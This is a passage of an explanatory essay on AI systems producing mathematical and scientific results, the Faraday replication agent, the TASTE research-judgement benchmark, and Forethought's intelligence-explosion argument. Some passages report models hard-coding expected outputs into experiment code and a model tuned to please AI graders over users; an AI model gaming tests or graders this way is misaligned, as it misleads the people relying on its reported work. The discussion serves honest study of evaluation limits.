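*Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (November 2026) describes in more detail how the work was divided. A minimum cut is the set of links with the smallest total weight whose removal splits a network in two. The paper studies how much information it takes to prove that a cut is minimum. Its author gave GPT-6 Astra an initial proof, and Astra produced a bound for general networks of $n$ points that grows roughly as $n^{3/2}$. Astra then found a different argument that lowered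 the bound to $n \log^2 n$. For a very large network, doubling the number of points multiplies the first bound by about 2.8 and the second by only a little over 2.

The paper's other main result, an algorithm, began when a colleague told the author that part of an earlier method also worked in this setting. The author wondered whether it could replace the existing approach and asked Astra to try. Astra quickly wrote up that part and identified the remaining obstacle. So people chose the problem and had the initial hunch, while Astra supplied much of the argument. Claude Opus 5.5 did most of the translation of the proofs into Lean.

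OpenAI has disclosed less about its linear programming result. Linear programming means finding the best value of a quantity such as a factory's profit, under constraints like limited labour and materials, where every relationship is a straight line. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the number of arithmetic steps in the known efficient methods can grow with the number of digits in the data. In OpenAI's algorithm, the number of steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints.

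OpenAI released this result together with the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI has not said how much computing time the disproof took, what the model was asked to do or how much people steered it. OpenAI disclosed more about the October batch. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of those results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

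None of these accounts describes the model's training. Both versions of Astra are finished products, and OpenAI's finished models have had extensive post-training, so the results can't show what pretraining would achieve alone. They do show that new results can come from combining or adapting published ideas, as the methods often do. For example, one of the October papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced, has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to rule them out. The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari as saying that nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the full Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic's AI proved in November.

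Persistence also seems to help. When an earlier OpenAI model solved a 50-year-old problem, the mathematician Thomas Bloom traced the core ideas to a 1983 paper. According to The Decoder, Bloom suspects that a person would have tried the natural version of the argument, seen it fail and given up, whereas the model kept trying small variations. If Bloom is right, the missing step had not been written down but was not especially deep, and a model could find it by trying variations on written arguments.

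### Replicating a published result

Experimental papers leave out more of the work than mathematical papers, which usually contain enough for a reader to check the argument. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could learn to fill in such gaps. They took 100 well-known papers in machine learning and AI for science and removed individual results figures to create 310 tasks. In each task, an agent had the rest of the paper, internet access, a seventh of a powerful chip and one hour to rerun the experiment and produce the missing figure. Many of the experiments were too big to run within these limits, so the agent also had to design a smaller version that still tested the paper's claim.

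Their agent, Faraday, is a 27-billion-parameter model that directs GPT-5.5, a coding model with perhaps 5 trillion parameters. They trained it with reinforcement learning on 242 of the tasks, all from machine learning:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a marking scheme for each task without seeing the original figure.
2. Faraday attempted the task.
3. GPT-5.5 acted as judge, with access to the original figure, Faraday's code and a record of everything it had done.
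4. The judge marked how closely the figure matched, whether it supported the paper's claim, whether the experiment tested what the paper described, how well Faraday used its computing time, and whether it had cheated.
5. Training reinforced the better attempts, using the average of three judgements to reduce noise.

According to the judge, Faraday beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks. It also beat them on 60% of the AI-for-science tasks, which it had not trained on. Its average score on those tasks was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than that of GPT-5.5 working alone. Faraday was also more likely to implement the mechanism a paper described, while the other models sometimes wrote the expected output directly into the code.

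The judge was the same model that Faraday used as a tool, so it might have been biased towards work in its own style. Falck and colleagues paid 20 PhD holders and PhD students to rank attempts as a check. These experts also preferred Faraday on attempts where the judge had rated it higher. That supports the judge's verdict in those cases but is weaker evidence about the average score.

Faraday's training shows that a model can learn research habits, such as deciding how to scale down an experiment, without written examples of them. But the judge had the original figure as a partial answer key, and a scientist working on a new question has nothing like it.

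The table shows who did what in these projects.

| Project | Chose the problem | Found the method | Carried it out | Judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum spanning trees | People, decades ago | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra, then the researchers | The researchers |
| Minimum cuts | The author | The author and GPT-6 Astra | Mostly AI models | The author, AI models and Lean |
| Polynomial Hirsch conjecture | People | OpenAI's internal model | OpenAI's internal model | Lean for correctness, people for importance |
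| Faraday | The original authors | The original authors, with gaps for Faraday to fill | Faraday and GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5, with the original figure |

### Judging the result

A proof can be correct without being important. Huiberts had not read the Hirsch disproof but believed it because it came with a Lean certificate, and she then worked out what it meant for her field. The conjecture concerned how many steps it can take to walk along the edges of a many-dimensional shape from one corner to another. That number limits the speed of the textbook version of a popular linear programming algorithm. Huiberts considers the disproof's practical relevance small because working versions of the algorithm use tricks that avoid the limit, and the smallest shape in the disproof has about $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions. But she points out that one common trick now provably speeds up the algorithm.

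A proof can exist long before anyone understands it. The day after the October release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. An earlier OpenAI model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and OpenAI reports that outside mathematicians then checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it.

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests whether models can judge which of two proposals for AI safety research is better, something nobody can automate yet. The test has 92 pairs of proposals and scores a model by how often it prefers the one that experienced researchers preferred. To make the labels reliable, the researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the test includes only pairs on which they had a strong preference.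 Even so, Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would match the labels only 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 matched 60% of them, the best score of any model tested.

Sixty per cent of 92 pairs is about 55, and random guessing would get at least that many right about 4% of the time. Fable 5 was the best of several models, so its true ability may be even closer to chance.

The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which project would have turned out better. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* also doubted that either the people or the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

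Another measurement is more favourable to the models. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* reports that Anthropic compared the next steps that people and models proposed in real research sessions. Claude Opus 4.7's step was judged better than the person's in 50% of cases, and Claude Mythos's in 60%. Choosing a next step is a narrower kind of judgement, since the project is already under way and the model has the earlier work as context. It may also be easier to train, because a researcher often finds out within hours whether a step was good.

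#### Missing records or missing checks

TASTE fits premise 1 of the plateau argument quite well. Experts' judgement is largely tacit, so pretraining could not have supplied much of it. But a low score on TASTE could also reflect the lack of a reward signal for reinforcement learning, since no program can grade a research proposal. Researchers can separate these explanations by testing models on tasks that have a reliable check but few written examples, or many written examples but no reliable check.

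In an experiment of the first kind, Anthropic had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 act as safety researchers, each trying to fix one known fault in a small model. Each copy searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the small model for about half an hour, checked its scores on safety benchmarks, and tried again. The copies found methods that reduced these faults, even though models are poor at predicting which proposals experts will like. They didn't need to recognise bad ideas in advance because they could check the benchmark scores after each short training run.

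Mathematics supports the same conclusion. Mathematicians leave much of their intuition unpublished, yet models have become extremely good at solving stated problems, where a checker can reward correct solutions. This evidence is weaker because the literature contains a huge number of finished proofs to learn from.

Quantum gravity is closer to the reverse case, with plenty of text and no checker. On 25 November 2026, a physicist posted a paper claiming a quantum theory of gravity and credited GPT-6 Astra in the acknowledgements. OpenAI's chief executive and president shared it. Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, objects that the paper uses an approach that stalled in the 1980s and solves none of the main problems from that time. Physicists have written about those problems for decades, so they were in the written record. However, it isn't clear how much of the paper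 was Astra's work, and a human physicist decided to publish it.

The lack of checks seems to explain more of the pattern than the lack of text. But premise 1 still matters, because a model most needs a check where it has no good examples to copy, and a base model has only examples to learn from.

Some judgements that look uncheckable may become checkable with time. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) builds questions about which of two options was the better choice, using later outcomes as the answers. Human reviewers who saw the outcomes agreed with the answer in 170 of 172 clear judgements. If a developer can collect enough decisions with known outcomes, it can reward a model for choosing well without asking an expert to explain why. This is easiest in software, where outcomes arrive quickly. For a research programme that takes ten years to succeed or fail, a developer would have to rely on old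 decisions, and rejected options are usually poorly recorded.

### Above the human-quality ceiling

Experts could in principle demonstrate whatever they haven't written down, but nobody can demonstrate superhuman research, so a developer can't buy recordings of it or find it in an archive.

Forethought considers what this would mean for a software intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems take over AI research and make it much faster without needing more hardware. It uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data one could easily get from human experts or from things they have built. Filtering the web, paying specialists and having models rebuild existing software all bring training data closer to this ceiling, but can't raise it above the ceiling because they extract skill that people already have.

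To go above the ceiling, AI systems would have to create the better data themselves, and Forethought suggests two ways to do this. A model can think for a long time to produce a better answer than usual, and a later model can learn to give answers of that quality directly. A model can also build practice tasks that teach a model to write better software than any that exists. This second method is possible because setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. OpenAI's results in mathematics, most of which came out after Forethought's article, fit this view, since people posed the problems and computers could check many of the solutions.

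Forethought's other concern is what it calls the "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the Transformer, the design behind most of them, because they were trained on millions of explanations, tutorials and programs that use it. When an AI system invents a replacement, no such material will exist. Forethought expects the first AI systems that match human researchers to still need far more examples than people do to learn something new. They could therefore match people at using known techniques but fall behind on techniques the systems have just invented.

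Adding the inventor's paper to the next model's training text would not help much, because models learned about the Transformer from other texts as well as the original paper. October's mathematics is a small-scale example of a discovery that lacked such texts. When OpenAI released the proofs, there were papers and some Lean code but no textbooks, lectures or answers to students' questions. A developer could have a model write thousands of varied explanations and examples, as EntiGraph did for a small set of articles, but that takes time and computing power.

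Forethought expects both problems to slow progress without stopping it. The argument depends on the handicap staying roughly constant. If three successive advances would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and the lack of human data makes each take 50% longer, they will take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. The total rises from 21 months to 31.5, but each advance still takes half as long as the one before. Once AI systems learn from as few examples as people do, the paradigm tax should disappear. Forethought would be surprised if these effects made the whole process more than twice as long.

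If the handicap instead grows, for example multiplying the three durations by 1.5, 3 and 6, every advance takes 18 months and progress no longer accelerates. Forethought gives reasons to expect a constant handicap, mainly that human data is equally absent at every stage above the ceiling, but it has no measurements from there. It also points out that a shortage of computing power might prevent the explosion even if a lack of data doesn't, because some improvements to training work well only in larger runs.

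### Where no judge can tell better from worse

The strongest reason to doubt that the handicap stays constant is that checking may get harder as the work gets better. All of Forethought's methods require a way to tell better answers from worse ones. Without one, thinking for longer produces more answers but no way to choose which to learn from. On this view, training stalls wherever nothing can judge the answers, however much computing power is available.

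Judges don't have to be very good if their mistakes are independent. If 101 judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 98% of the time. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so asking more of them adds little. Training would then reinforce those mistakes, as with the melting point copied from one handbook. Averaging three judgements, as Falck and colleagues did, reduces random noise in GPT-5.5's marks but doesn't remove any bias.

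Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted. He thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which isn't always what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression of one model, though he reports that most of the feedback was negative.

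Using human judges would limit training in a different way. Suppose two experts agree on 77% of pairs because each is independently right 87% of the time. A model that judged every pair correctly would match either expert on 87% of them. On the other 13%, the expert would mark the model wrong, and training on those marks would make the model worse. The model could learn from these disagreements only if someone found out who was right.

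In many fields, experiments can test work that human experts can't judge. A theory that no physicist understands can still predict a measurement correctly, and a drug works or fails regardless of who designed it. These tests are as reliable for work above human level as for work below it, but they may be slow and expensive. A system that can check a proof in minutes might have to wait years for a clinical trial, so progress beyond human experts could be much faster in some fields than in others.

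AI researchers can test many ideas within hours by training a small model and measuring it. This supports Forethought's expectation that the process would continue, at least for improvements that such tests can measure. Safety research only partly shares this advantage. Anthropic's experiment succeeded on faults that a benchmark could measure, and the company cites a warning that where no such benchmark exists, flawed human judgement could let an automated researcher's errors go unnoticed. Baig and colleagues built TASTE because automating safety research will require models to generate and evaluate ideas that are hard to verify. AI systems could therefore become much better at improving models' capabilities before anyone can rely on them to judge safety proposals.
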